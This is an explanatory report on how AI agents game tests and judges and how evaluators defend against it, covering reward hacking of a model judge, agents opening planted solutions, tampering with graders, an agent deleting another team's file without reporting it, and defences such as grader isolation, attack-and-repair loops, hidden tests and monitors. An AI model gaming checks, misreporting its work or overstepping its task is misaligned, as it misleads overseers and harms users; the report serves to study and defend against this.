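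In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal by itself. Their search program connected transistors through programmable switches and rewarded a strong oscillating output. Some of the successful circuits acted as radio receivers. They used the tracks of the circuit board as an aerial and amplified a signal from nearby computers instead of generating their own.

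Again the instrument's reading was correct, since the output did oscillate. The mistake was to assume that the circuit was the source. More precise measurement would not have revealed this, but the test could have been repeated with the computers switched off, when a true oscillator would have kept going. The surroundings are part of a physical test, and a device may depend on something in them that will be missing where people use it.

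Both circuits were fitted results. Luo and colleagues would find no violation, because neither search program knew it was taking a shortcut. Fitting requires only many attempts and a score that rewards the wrong thing.

### Training against a judge

In *Gaia2*, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) saw an agent learn to fool a model judge. Their benchmark gives agents everyday tasks on a simulated phone. Its checker compares every action that changes something, such as sending an email, with a reference solution. A program checks exact details, such as which email the agent answered, and a language model judges whether free text means the same as the reference. On 450 attempts that people had labelled, 1% of the work this checker accepted was wrong, compared with 47% when the same language model judged everything.

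Froger and colleagues then used an early version of the checker as the reward in training. In search tasks, such as finding the city where most of the user's friends live, the only action to check is the final message, so the verdict depended mainly on the judge. The agent learned to fill its messages with increasingly complicated fragments of code. In one message, it said it had found the contact with the most calendar events but gave a long series of nested commands instead of a name, and the judge accepted it. An additional check on the style of messages stopped this trick.

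The problem could not have been predicted from the 1% error rate, because that rate comes from ordinary attempts by agents built on various models. Training searches for whatever the checker gets wrong, so a type of message that never appears in 450 ordinary attempts can become common once it earns a reward.

A checking program can also have gaps, as the GPU cases show, but a person can usually read its code and fix the rule that let the bad work through. Nobody can list everything a language model will accept, because it gives a verdict on any text, including text unlike anything in its training. Small changes in a message can also make the model slightly more or less likely to accept it, so an agent in training can drift towards messages that get accepted without finding a definite gap. A pass-or-fail program gives the agent less of this guidance, although a timer or an area measurement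 gives plenty.

Programmed tests and model judges also differ in how far a designer can separate the work from the check. An evaluator can move a timer out of the agent's reach, for example into another process or onto another machine. A judge has to read the agent's text in the same input as its own instructions, so that text can distort its judgment. But a judge may catch a trick that nobody foresaw, whereas a program tests only what its author thought of. Lin and colleagues had a language model read every submission partly for that reason.

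### How often do current agents cheat?

The most recent comparison across models is Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched on 1 December 2026. It reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Among the 20 models tested were:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
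| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates. InternetUA reports that models with downloadable weights from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst.

The scenarios only partly resemble engineering work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one in which an agent had to free up space in a build cache, a shared store of compiled files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. Engineering teams do use such caches, but the agent did free the space, and its fault was damaging another team's work. Gray Swan's idea of cheating is therefore wider than passing a test with a bad product. The published descriptions mention no circuits, simulators or timed kernels,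 and Gray Swan keeps the test items private to keep them out of training data. An agent could do well in these scenarios and still write kernels that exploit a loose tolerance.

A model's violation rate on one set of tasks is also a poor guide to its rate on another, because much depends on whether a task offers a shortcut. In Luo and colleagues' data, GPT-5.6 Sol had violations on 68% of the tasks it passed in SWE-bench Pro, 13% in command-line tasks and 6% in tasks about writing software tests. The corresponding rates for Fable 5 were 75%, 1% and 15%.

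Agents may also cheat more when they can see how they are scored. Luo and colleagues cite an older result from the evaluation group METR, in which OpenAI's o3 cheated in 30.4% of attempts on one benchmark and 0.7% on another. One possible reason is that agents could see the scoring function in the first. Tasks such as reducing a circuit's area or a kernel's running time usually show the agent exactly what earns a better score, so they may be more like the first benchmark.

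All such rates also depend on someone noticing the cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a language model to search its own evaluation records for cheating, and treats the resulting figures as lower bounds because the model may have missed some cases.

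## How well do defences against gaming work?

The basic defence against interference is to keep the grader, the program that runs the tests and gives the verdict, where the agent's code can't reach it.

### Moving the grader out of reach

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) automated this for Terminal Bench, a set of command-line tasks such as repairing software or setting up a server. Its system runs a known good solution in a throwaway copy of the task and records where the solution changes files. When an agent finishes, the system copies only the files in those places to a fresh environment and runs the grader there. The agent can't alter the grader this way, though it can still hand in bad work.

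To measure the effect, the researchers told three strong agents to pass 102 tasks without doing them. In some attempts the agents had only the task description, and in others they could also read the grader's code. The last column shows results with a repair process added, which is described below.

| Agent and attempt | Original grader | Isolated | Isolated and repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cheating, task description only** | | | |
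| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.5% | 19.9% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% | 19.9% | 8.2% |
| **Cheating, grader's code visible** | | | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.4% | 89.9% | 49.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.3% | 78.4% | 40.2% |
| **Honest attempts that passed** | | | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.5% | 91.2% | 92.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |
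| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.7% | 81.4% | 79.1% |

Isolation alone more than halved successful cheating by Sol and Opus, and honest work passed as often as before. It worked even better against known tricks, cutting Opus's cheating success rate from 95% to 18% when Opus was given descriptions of published exploits. But isolation made almost no difference when agents could read the grader, because they could hand in files that satisfied its particular checks without interfering with it. Such fitted results pass however well the grader is protected.

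Isolation also depends on which files are copied across. In a task to repair an astronomy library, the system at first copied the whole project folder, including test files that the agent could have rewritten.

GPU kernels and similar code are harder to isolate, because the evaluator has to time them on the processor where they run. *CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluator for Huawei's Ascend AI processors. It runs each operator (a basic calculation such as softmax) in a fresh process, which makes it harder for a kernel to reuse stored results. It rejects runs in which the timing functions can no longer be trusted. It also calculates the shortest time the hardware could need and flags any faster result for review.

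Gao and colleagues don't report how much gaming these measures prevent, and the measures restrict a legitimate way to gain speed, spreading a kernel's work over several queues, because the team's measuring tools can't yet follow every queue reliably. The team also tries not to reject good kernels over harmless rounding errors, which can be large in relative terms when the right answer is close to zero. For such outputs, the evaluator runs the reference calculation on an ordinary processor at the same precision and allows the kernel up to twice as many errors as that run produces.

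### Agents that attack and repair the grader

Zeng and colleagues used a weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna, as both attacker and repairer to close the holes that isolation left. The attacker reads the grader's code and tries to pass without doing the task. If it succeeds, the repairer changes the grader or the list of files allowed across the isolation boundary. The system keeps the change only if known good solutions still pass, a fresh agent can still solve the task honestly, and a review finds that the change hasn't weakened the tests. The attacker then starts on the new version.

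The repairs reduced the cheating rate to between 8% and 12% for agents that couldn't read the grader. Honest pass rates stayed within about two percentage points of their original levels. Agents that could read the grader still cheated successfully in 40% to 63% of attempts. An agent may gain similar knowledge during training without seeing the grader's code, since it can learn what the grader accepts over thousands of attempts.

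Repeated rounds of attack and repair worked better than a single repair. For comparison, the researchers collected up to 15 successful attacks on each task and made one repair. With the same safeguards for honest work, Opus still succeeded in cheating in 83.3% of attempts when it read the grader. Without the safeguards, the single repair lowered this to 72.5%, but the share of honest attempts that passed fell from 94.4% to 83.0%. With the repeated process, cheating succeeded in 63.1% of attempts, and 91.2% of honest attempts passed.

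These rates show what agents can do when told to cheat, not how often they cheat unprompted. They also rely on a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to judge which passes were cheating. All 102 tasks had known good solutions for the repairer to test against, but a new engineering design usually has none.

An earlier version of the process had weaker safeguards for honest work, and it rejected some honest solutions as well as blocking cheating. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) applied it to 77 Terminal Bench tasks, with Gemini 3 Flash as attacker and repairer. Cheating by the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 39.2% to 16.7% of attempts, but its honest pass rate also fell, from 76.1% to 65.2%. If the agent's real ability was the same in both tests, the repaired graders rejected about one in seven of the honest solutions that would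 have passed before. In one task, the repairer added a test that compared part of a statistical calculation with a reference. The test blocked faked results but also failed agents that had solved the problem with a slightly different formula.

On KernelBench, the repaired grader rejected all 133 of Gemini's attacks based on published exploits, 62% of which had succeeded before the repair, but it also rejected every honest kernel. The system had checked each repair against only one reference program, which did not use PyTorch's standard function for loading custom GPU code. When the repairer blocked that function, the reference program still passed, so nobody noticed that honest kernels would fail.

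Zhong and colleagues then showed the model which honest kernels had failed and had it relax the rules. The final grader passed 98% of Gemini's honest kernels and 92% of Claude Opus 4.7's, and the attacks still failed. But relaxing an intermediate version in the same way raised the success rate of Gemini's own attacks from 0% to 61%, so that version had looked secure only because it rejected everything.

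The final 0% has limits too. The researchers replayed a fixed set of attacks, so the attackers couldn't adapt to the new grader. They also counted an attack as successful only if the reported speedup was at least 12 times, although a smaller false speedup could still mislead an engineer.

Some graders can't be repaired by adding rules. One Terminal Bench task asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, so that nobody can recover the data. Inside the test environment, secure deletion and ordinary deletion leave the same visible result, so the evaluator needs access to the underlying disk to tell them apart.

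### Testing a part inside the whole system

A kernel tuned to pass an isolated test may still be useless in the program that needs it. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *RealisticTritonBench*, therefore test generated kernels inside the software they were meant for. The 31 tasks come from developers' changes to PyTorch, vLLM and SGLang, which are software for training or running AI models. Each kernel first goes through the project's own unit tests, which check the component separately. Where possible, the researchers then run a complete AI model with the new kernel and measure the model's accuracy on a standard benchmark and its response time.

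Across five language models, 43.23% of attempts passed all the unit tests, but only 18.71% met the full standard. One kernel, for example, passed the unit tests but made the AI model worse at school maths problems. It added up partial results in whatever order the GPU finished them, and it rounded its results differently from the original. The order of addition matters because computers round. In 16-bit arithmetic, (2,048 + 1) + 1 gives 2,048, while 2,048 + (1 + 1) gives 2,050. Each error was small enough to pass the unit tests, but the errors built up over dozens of layers and thousands of generated words.

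A stricter tolerance in the unit test wouldn't easily solve this, because the acceptable error depends on how many layers use the kernel, how long the answers are and what precision the rest of the system uses. Somebody testing the kernel alone may not know any of these.

Huang and colleagues argue that full-system tests should also block several kinds of gaming. A separate program measures the time from sending a request to receiving the answer, so its timing includes work hidden in another GPU queue. Stored outputs soon become wrong because the inputs keep changing, and careless use of lower precision should reduce the measured accuracy. They base this on the design of their benchmark and did not test it on kernels built to cheat.

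Most of the failures described look like ordinary errors or slow code, so the fall from 43% to 19% doesn't measure how much cheating the full test caught. The standard is also demanding, since a kernel has to reach at least 98% of the speed of the version expert developers had accepted. A correct kernel that is 3% slower fails, although it might be good enough for someone without an expert version.

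### Separate tests for repair and for acceptance

Agents need detailed error reports to repair their work, but they can also use these reports to fit their work to the tests. Yu, Deng and colleagues (2026) faced this problem at Nvidia in *Agentic Hardware Design as Repository-Level Code Evolution*. Their agent, based on GPT-5.3, wrote and repaired circuits and testbenches until they passed. It solved 47.8% of the tasks in its first round and eventually all but one, whose test contradicted its specification. The hardest set took 82 rounds.

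In every round, the agent could read the simulator's messages, logs and failure records, and the same tests decided whether the final design was acceptable. The researchers warn that some designs may pass only those tests, but they didn't measure how many.

One proposed defence uses one set of tests during repair and another for the final verdict. The agent would get full error reports from the first set but never see the second, which could include random inputs, formal equivalence checks or comparison with an independent reference model. The reference model is a separate implementation of the same specification. It gives the right answer for any input, so nobody has to choose the test cases in advance.

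Random inputs work well against designs that fit a few known cases. If a design is wrong on a fraction *q* of all inputs, the chance that it passes *n* random tests is

P(pass) = (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>

The full adder without its last carry term is wrong on one input in eight, so it has about a 0.1% chance of passing 50 random tests. But a circuit that fails on one input in a million has a 99.9% chance of passing 1,000 random tests. The inputs must also be unpredictable, because an agent that can work out the random generator's seed can work out the tests.

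Gao and colleagues use a similar split, with 20 public and 80 hidden test cases for each operator. The public cases still count towards the final score, so a kernel that works only on those would pass a fifth of the tests. The hidden cases will run on a server that they were still preparing when they published. Such a server has to limit what it reports, because an agent that can submit repeatedly and see its score can use the hidden tests as feedback too.

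Nobody measured how often this separation would lead to acceptable circuits being rejected. Such rejections are probably most common where the specification is vague. For example, the specification might not define a circuit's output during reset, while the reference model outputs zero. An agent that sees the test fail can change its design to match, but if the test is hidden, an equally reasonable design with a different output fails. People who write hidden tests therefore have to check that the specification includes every requirement they test.

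### Shortcuts planted on purpose

A secure grader doesn't show whether an agent would cheat if it could. To find out, researchers can leave an easy shortcut in the task and record whether the agent takes it. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) did this with text games such as Wordle. They gave agents a simulated file system that contained a hidden answer, a bug in the game's code or, in two-player games, the opponent's instructions. Software recorded every use of these shortcuts, so no model judge had to interpret the agent's behaviour.

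Twelve models, most of them now old, took a shortcut in 17.2% of cases on average. Rates ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 9.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 20.2%. Rates also varied widely by kind of shortcut. GPT-5.4 never opened the hidden answer but exploited the bug in 28% of cases. Grok opened the answer in 56.3% of cases but never tampered with the opponent's instructions. In further experiments, agents generally cheated more on harder games, and an explicit ban reduced cheating but did not end it.

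Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, brought the method to 89 practical command-line tasks. They put the solution and the tests in a folder called "admin" and varied what they told the agent. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent opened those files:

| Model | No warning | Vague warning about shortcuts | Warning about a leak | Told not to open solutions or tests | Told not to read the folder |
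|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

Instructions are an easy defence to add, and those that described the problem worked well for four of the five models. But a designer who knew exactly where the leak was would remove it, so the vague warning is more realistic. It left gaming rates of 12% to 25% for those four models and raised Gemini's.

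The figures in the first column may overstate dishonesty. A note in the folder explained what the files were for but didn't forbid reading them, and the software counted any access as cheating. In one run without a warning, Opus read the tests, reported this to the user and offered to redo the work without them. The last two columns are better evidence of misconduct, because there the agents ignored a clear instruction. The software can't detect shortcuts that nobody planted, so even an agent with a rate of zero may have cheated in another way.

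As in Luo and colleagues' data, cheating rates on one benchmark didn't carry over to others. Roth and colleagues ran all of these models except Gemini on two older cheating benchmarks. The models cheated on 78% to 100% of tasks in the one where the tests contradicted the specification, and on at most 2% in the other.

### Can a fixed check stay good enough?

All these defences deal with weaknesses that somebody has found or expected. *The Verification Horizon*, by Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026), argues that no fixed reward can stay effective as models improve, so developers have to keep revising their checks. A test or a judge only approximates what a person wants, and training rewards a model for exploiting the difference as well as for doing good work. Stronger models find differences that weaker ones missed.

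The main evidence comes from a model trained to repair software and rewarded for passing the project's tests. The team had already removed later fixes from the stored history and cut off the internet for tasks that didn't need it. The model still looked for an existing solution in 4.3% of training attempts, and 72% of those passed, compared with 60% of all attempts. The team then added a monitor that checked the record of each attempt against a list of suspicious actions and lowered the reward when it found one. After each stretch of training, a reviewing agent looked for new tricks and added them to the list.

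On three sets of repair tasks, the average results were:

| | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without suspicious actions | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed with suspicious actions | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |

Anyone who chose a model using only the last row would have picked the one that cheated. Late in training without a monitor, the overall pass rate could stay high while the share of clean passes fell sharply, as expected from the argument.

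But the same monitor that shaped the training also decided which passes were clean. If a model had learned a trick missing from the list, passes that used it would count as clean, and honest attempts flagged by mistake count as cheating. The team also compared an updated monitor only with no monitor, not with a fixed one, so the results don't show how much the updating helped.

*The Verification Horizon* also cites Rice's theorem, which rules out any general method for deciding whether an arbitrary program has a given behaviour. This is weaker support than it seems, because the theorem doesn't rule out a proof about a particular program, and a grader can reject any work that comes without one. The theorem also doesn't apply to ordinary digital circuits, which have a finite number of states that a checker could in principle examine in full.

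A fixed check can keep working as agents become more capable, and the best example is a proof over all inputs. If an equivalence checker has proved that an agent's adder matches a correct reference on every input, even a more capable agent can't find an input on which that adder fails. The same check will work for any future agent, as long as the checker is sound and the agent can't tamper with it.

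This protection requires a complete proof, because a circuit that passes a check of 20 clock cycles may still fail in the 21st. But a grader that accepted only complete proofs would have rejected 15 of the 23 circuits that passed all of Zhang and colleagues' further checks, and some or all of those 15 may have been correct.

A proof also covers only the property that somebody wrote down. A proof that two adders give the same outputs doesn't cover their power use. The Qwen Team's argument still holds here, because a stronger agent may find gaps in the specification that its writers missed. In Lahiri's example of the two lists, a program that always returned an empty list would have passed the proof.

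## When is execution worth its cost, and where does a model judge still help?

Model judges are sometimes slower than execution. In the building-design experiment by Jiang and colleagues, runs took more than twice as long with a model judge as with the physics engine. A judge can save money only when the test needs a lot of computing, equipment or human time.

### What one verdict costs

Alvanaki and colleagues report that 1,556 verdicts cost $27.89 with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, or 1.8 cents each, and $5.00 with Qwen 3 Coder, or 0.3 cents each. Generating a circuit cost about 1 cent on average, so a Gemini verdict cost nearly twice as much as the average circuit it judged. Judges can also be fast. OpenHands' *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (2026) describes a small model that scores a coding agent's work in about a second or less.

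Most published figures for other checks give a time or a price, but not both, and they cover different amounts of work:

| Check | Time or price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Small trained judge | About 1 second | OpenHands |
| General-purpose model judge | 0.3 to 1.8 cents | Alvanaki and colleagues |
| Compiling and simulating a small circuit | Quick enough for repeated repair | Yu and colleagues |
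| Equivalence checks among up to 20 circuits | 16 minutes (median), plus a software licence | Alvanaki and colleagues |
| Simulating a processor on a full-length program | More than 3 hours | Itoh and Kadomoto |
| Chip synthesis, layout, timing and power analysis | Up to days or weeks | Yu and colleagues |
| Trying firmware on a real board | 2.6 minutes of a person's time | Zhao and colleagues |
| Making and X-raying a powder | 4 hours in the furnace, 8 minutes in the diffractometer | Szymanski and colleagues |

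The "days or weeks" figure applies to large designs and the most accurate analysis. Small chips take less time. Krishna and colleagues' agent produced several processor variants with finished layouts in 12 hours. Laboratory results also take longer than the furnace time alone. The second Berkeley laboratory made 352 samples in 53 days, fewer than seven a day.

A physical test can be quick and inexpensive. The 2.6 minutes for firmware include wiring the circuit, loading the program and watching what it does. If an engineer's time costs $60 an hour, the test costs $2.60, about 145 times the price of a verdict from Gemini but far less than a week of chip analysis.

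### Building the test

Someone also has to build the test before it can be run. Zhao and colleagues had agents do most of this work for EmbedGym. On the first type of board, the agents took 66 minutes and $7.94 per task to write a hardware specification, a software model of the component, the task and its hidden tests. Each further combination of board and framework took 30 minutes and $1.97. People spent 4.6 minutes per task, with 2.0 minutes on choosing reference documents and approving the specification and 2.6 minutes on the physical board.

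At those rates, building one task for all six combinations costs $17.79, or about $3 per combination. Zhao and colleagues then used each test for 24 attempts, by eight models with three levels of access to the simulator. Spread over those attempts, the cost is about 12 cents per verdict. A company that needs a test for a single product can't spread the cost this way. Component makers had also already published datasheets, and other programmers had written driver software that the agents could test their models against, but a new sensor might have neither.

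A cheap test can be a bad one, but paying more doesn't guarantee a better one. In the experiment on testbenches written by language models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's testbenches cost 13.7 cents each and were weaker than Gemini's, which cost 4.7 cents each.

Once a good test exists, giving the agent access to it can be a better use of money than buying a stronger model. With full access to the simulated hardware, the small model GPT-6 Luna passed 89.0% of the firmware tasks for 0.26 cents per task. Gemini 3.8 Flash, with only a compiler, passed 90.3% for 19 cents per task. These figures include only the language model charges, not the cost of running the simulator. The pass rate of agents without full access levelled off near 80%, even when they kept working until they had spent ten times the cost of their first working build.

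### What slow feedback does to an agent

An agent that learns by trial has to wait for one verdict before it can use it in the next attempt. The hardest set of circuit tasks that Yu and colleagues tried took 82 rounds. With slower tests, the waiting alone would add up to:

| Time per verdict | Waiting time for 82 rounds |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 14 minutes |
| 2 hours | 7 days |
| 1 day | 12 weeks |
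| 1 week | 19 months |

The two-hour figure comes from an earlier project in which Yu and others had an agent improve programs that solve logic problems. Each full evaluation took about two hours on about 800 computers running in parallel, or roughly 1,600 machine-hours. Adding computers shortens each round but can't remove the wait between rounds.

Slow checks also give an agent a reason to make several changes at once. Suppose it narrows a counter and rewrites an adder, then runs a week of layout and timing analysis on the chip design. If the new design is 5% faster, the result doesn't show which change helped, or whether one of them made things worse. Testing each change separately would take another week or a second set of machines.

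Training has the same problem on a larger scale, because each update of the model needs verdicts on a new batch of answers. SiliconGym's comparison of free and commercial tools used 200 updates. If each batch took a day to test and training waited for the verdicts, those updates would take 200 days. Developers can let training continue while the tests run, but the verdicts then describe answers from an older version of the model.

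The usual way to reduce the time spent on slow tests is to run fast checks first. Compilation and simulation remove broken designs, quick estimates of power and delay guide the search, and only the best candidates go through full layout. This saves a lot of time, but the agent then optimises against the estimates, including their errors, so some designs need full layout during the search, as well as the winner at the end.

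### When a judge pays for itself

A model judge can be one of those fast checks. Suppose it reads every design, and only the designs it accepts go on to an expensive test. Let *j* be the cost of judging a design and *e* the cost of testing it. As before, *p* is the share of designs that are correct, *r* the judge's recall and *f* its false-accept rate. Assume the test is always correct.

For every design, the judge costs *j*. It accepts a share *pr* + (1 − *p*)*f* of all designs, and each of those costs *e* to test. The test then confirms the correct ones, a share *pr* of all designs. Each confirmed design therefore costs

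with a judge: [*j* + *e*(*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)] / *pr*

without a judge: *e* / *p*

Gemini 2.5 Flash's error rates on circuits were *r* = 0.64 and *f* = 0.294, and about 58% of the circuits were correct. With those numbers, a confirmed design costs 1.33*e* + 2.7*j* with the judge and 1.72*e* without it. Setting the two costs equal gives a simple rule. The judge saves money if

*j* < *e*(1 − *p*)(*r* − *f*)

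Here the limit is 0.42 × 0.346 × *e*, or about 0.15*e*. The last factor, *r* − *f*, is the Youden index, so a judge is worth most when it separates good work from bad and much of the work is bad. If 90% of the designs were correct, the limit would fall to 0.035*e*. A judge therefore saves less as agents improve, even if its error rates stay the same.

The rule also applies to other low-cost checks. If a check never rejects correct work, *r* = 1 and the limit is the share of all designs that it rejects. SiliconGym replayed 256 answers from training, and 150 failed before synthesis. If all 150 were wrong, the earlier checks were worth running at up to 59% of the cost of synthesis.

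A wrong acceptance does little harm in this arrangement, because the test still catches the fault and the only loss is the price of one test. Rejections are more serious, since nobody tests the rejected designs and Gemini rejects 36% of the correct ones. Somebody has to pay for replacements. If each candidate costs *g* to generate, the two costs become

with a judge: [*g* + *j* + *e*(*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)] / *pr*

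without a judge: (*g* + *e*) / *p*

and the judge saves money if

*j* < *e*(1 − *p*)(*r* − *f*) − *g*(1 − *r*)

With 1 cent per circuit and 1.8 cents per verdict, a confirmed circuit costs:

| Cost of one test | Without a judge | With a judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | 3.4 cents | 8.8 cents |
| $1 | $1.74 | $1.41 |
| $100 | $172 | $133 |

The judge starts to save money when a test costs about 15 cents. It therefore makes little sense before a quick simulation with an existing testbench, but it can make sense before layout or a test that needs a person. If generating a candidate costs more than about 40% of the price of testing it, this judge loses money even if its verdicts are free. An agent that has spent 12 hours on a processor should run a ten-minute simulation rather than discard the design because Gemini rejected it.

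The formula also assumes that rejections are spread evenly across tasks. If a judge rejects a particular way of writing a circuit, it may reject every correct answer to one task, and then generating more answers won't help.

### Better judges and better ways to ask

Newer judges can change the result a lot. Mahmud gave 12 models small circuits to review, half of them correct. Eleven of the models accepted at most 3.5% of the wrong circuits, but the share of correct circuits they rejected ranged from 1.8% to 58.8%. The table puts three of these judges into the formula, again with 58% of designs correct:

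| Judge | Wrong accepted | Correct rejected | Cost per confirmed design | Judge pays if *j* is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29.4% | 36.0% | 1.33*e* + 2.7*j* | 0.15*e* |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% | 1.03*e* + 4.2*j* | 0.17*e* |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% | 1.04*e* + 2.4*j* | 0.28*e* |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% | 1.03*e* + 1.8*j* | 0.40*e* |

(The last two columns leave out the cost of generating candidates.)

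Few of the designs that GPT-4.1 approves fail the test, but it has to judge more than four designs for each one that the test confirms. Haiku rejects so few correct designs that, if its verdicts were free, screening designs with it before testing would save money even if each candidate cost 20 times as much as a test.

Haiku would probably perform worse on real projects. The circuits were single modules of 6 to 134 lines, and most came from VerilogEval, whose correct answers may be in the models' training data. Most of the incorrect circuits came from Qwen2.5-Coder, an old model, and Li's results on software patches suggest that stronger agents make errors that are harder for judges to spot. On the 22 pairs that the reviewers found hardest, the best reviewer judged both circuits correctly only 77% of the time.

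A team that wants to use the formula should therefore measure *r* and *f* on its own agents' work rather than on correct circuits with simple errors planted in them. On the same 42 designs, Mahmud's reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 planted ones, so estimating *f* from planted errors would have given about a third of its true value.

A model judge's accuracy can also depend on whether it is asked to explain its reasoning before or after the verdict. Mahmud's standard format put the verdict first and the explanation second. In 15 answers, a model gave its verdict and then argued for the opposite conclusion. Asking for a step-by-step explanation before the verdict corrected all 15 and raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 70% to 86%. Asking for the same explanation after the verdict tripled the length of the answers but didn't make them more accurate.

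Asking the same judge five times and taking the majority vote didn't help either. Between 93% and 94% of the circuits got the same verdict all five times, so the judge mostly repeated its errors and voting couldn't remove them. A vote among three models from different companies only matched the best single model. Extra money is better spent on having a judge reason before its verdict than on repeating the verdict.

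### Checking the plan before a simulation

A check before the run can also find mistakes that the run would hide. Yang (2026), in *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation*, built a system in which one agent turns a scientist's request into a written specification and another writes and runs the simulation. Between them is a "Judge Agent", which makes five checks before the run:

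- Do the units match?
- Are the starting conditions and the conditions at the edges complete and consistent?
- Does the problem have a single, stable solution that the chosen method will approach?
- What kind of problem is it?
- Can the available computer reach the required accuracy?

In a combustion problem, for example, some reactions happen far faster than others, which would make a simple time-stepping method unstable. The Judge rejects that method, and the system chooses another. After a rejection, the system can redesign its plan up to three times. The Judge also checks the finished result for problems such as lost mass, broken symmetry and physically impossible values.

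Twelve outside scientists submitted 72 problems they had already solved themselves. The system succeeded on 53% without the Judge and 89% with it. This gain can't be attributed entirely to the checks before the run, because the 89% also reflects the audit afterwards. It includes six results that the audit flagged, five of which Yang counts as resolved after consultation with an expert. Without those six, the success rate was 81%.

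A separate count shows how much the checks before the run and the audit each contributed. Across 134 cases, including 50 designed to cause trouble, the system without the Judge gave 56 wrong answers with no warning. The five checks before the run reduced this to eight, and the audit reduced it to two. Both remaining failures were at points where a tiny change in conditions leads to a completely different solution, as when a column could buckle to either side.

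Yang presents the checks as standard mathematics, and a program can do some of them without a model's judgment, such as comparing units or adding up the mass before and after. Classifying a problem, or deciding whether the conditions describe it completely, takes more interpretation. The article doesn't state which decisions come from fixed rules and which from a language model, so the results can't show what a model's judgment added. They are better evidence for checking the plan than for having a model judge by reading.

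A language model writes the specification that all the checks rely on. Given 20 deliberately vague or incomplete requests, it wrote wrong equations for four. The Judge detected all four, and the system corrected three without help. But a specification can be mathematically sound and still describe the wrong problem. None of the five checks compares the specification with what the scientist wanted.

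The comparison has other weaknesses. The Judge gives the system extra attempts, which may explain part of the gain. Yang is the sole author and owns the company that develops the system, although an independent coordinator collected the 72 problems before anyone ran them. Still, the checks added only 12% to the running time on average. Yang estimates that a human analyst would need two to four hours per problem to do the same checks.

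### Choosing attempts and catching errors early

A judge that isn't reliable enough to accept work can still help choose which attempt to use. OpenHands tested its small judge on software tasks where some of an agent's eight attempts had succeeded and others had failed. Picking the attempt with the highest score succeeded 73.8% of the time, compared with 57.9% for picking at random. When the agent instead stopped at the first attempt that scored above a threshold, it needed an average of 1.35 attempts rather than eight, and its success rate was 17.7 points above random choice.

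These are the company's own figures, and they exclude tasks on which every attempt failed. On those tasks, using a judge to stop early only produces a bad result sooner. An execution check on the chosen attempt would catch many of these failures, and would take one or two runs instead of eight.

A judge can also check the agent's work during the run. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the error typically occurred 18% of the way through, long before the failure became visible. Most of those runs already contained evidence against the error. A judge that detected the error soon after it occurred could prevent most of the wasted work, which matters more when the remaining steps include slow simulations or experiments.

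Noticing the error isn't enough, though. In 31% of the runs, something flagged a problem but no response removed the error. Returning the agent to its state before the mistake would have fixed the problem in only 35 of the 95 runs. In most of the others, the error came from a plan or rule that the agent would have followed again. A useful warning therefore has to identify what is wrong with the plan. Wang and colleagues inferred from the records which controls could have helped, and didn't test a judge during live runs.

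### Work that runs but that nobody wants to use

Some qualities don't affect the result of a run. Engineers use Simulink to describe a system, such as a motor and its controller, as a diagram of connected blocks and then simulate it. In *SimuVerity*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build 101 Simulink models from written specifications in ten fields, from batteries to aircraft.

Their evaluator first checks that the model exists, runs and contains the required functions and connections. It then simulates normal operation, disturbances, faults and recovery. The results give up to six scores, for qualities such as accuracy, robustness and speed of response, which the evaluator combines by multiplication:

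total = *v*₁^*w*₁ × *v*₂^*w*₂ × … × *v*₆^*w*₆

where each *v* is a score and the weights *w* add up to 1. A model that scores zero on one quality therefore scores zero overall, however good the rest is. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, averaged 42.86 out of 100, while the reference models averaged 96.01.

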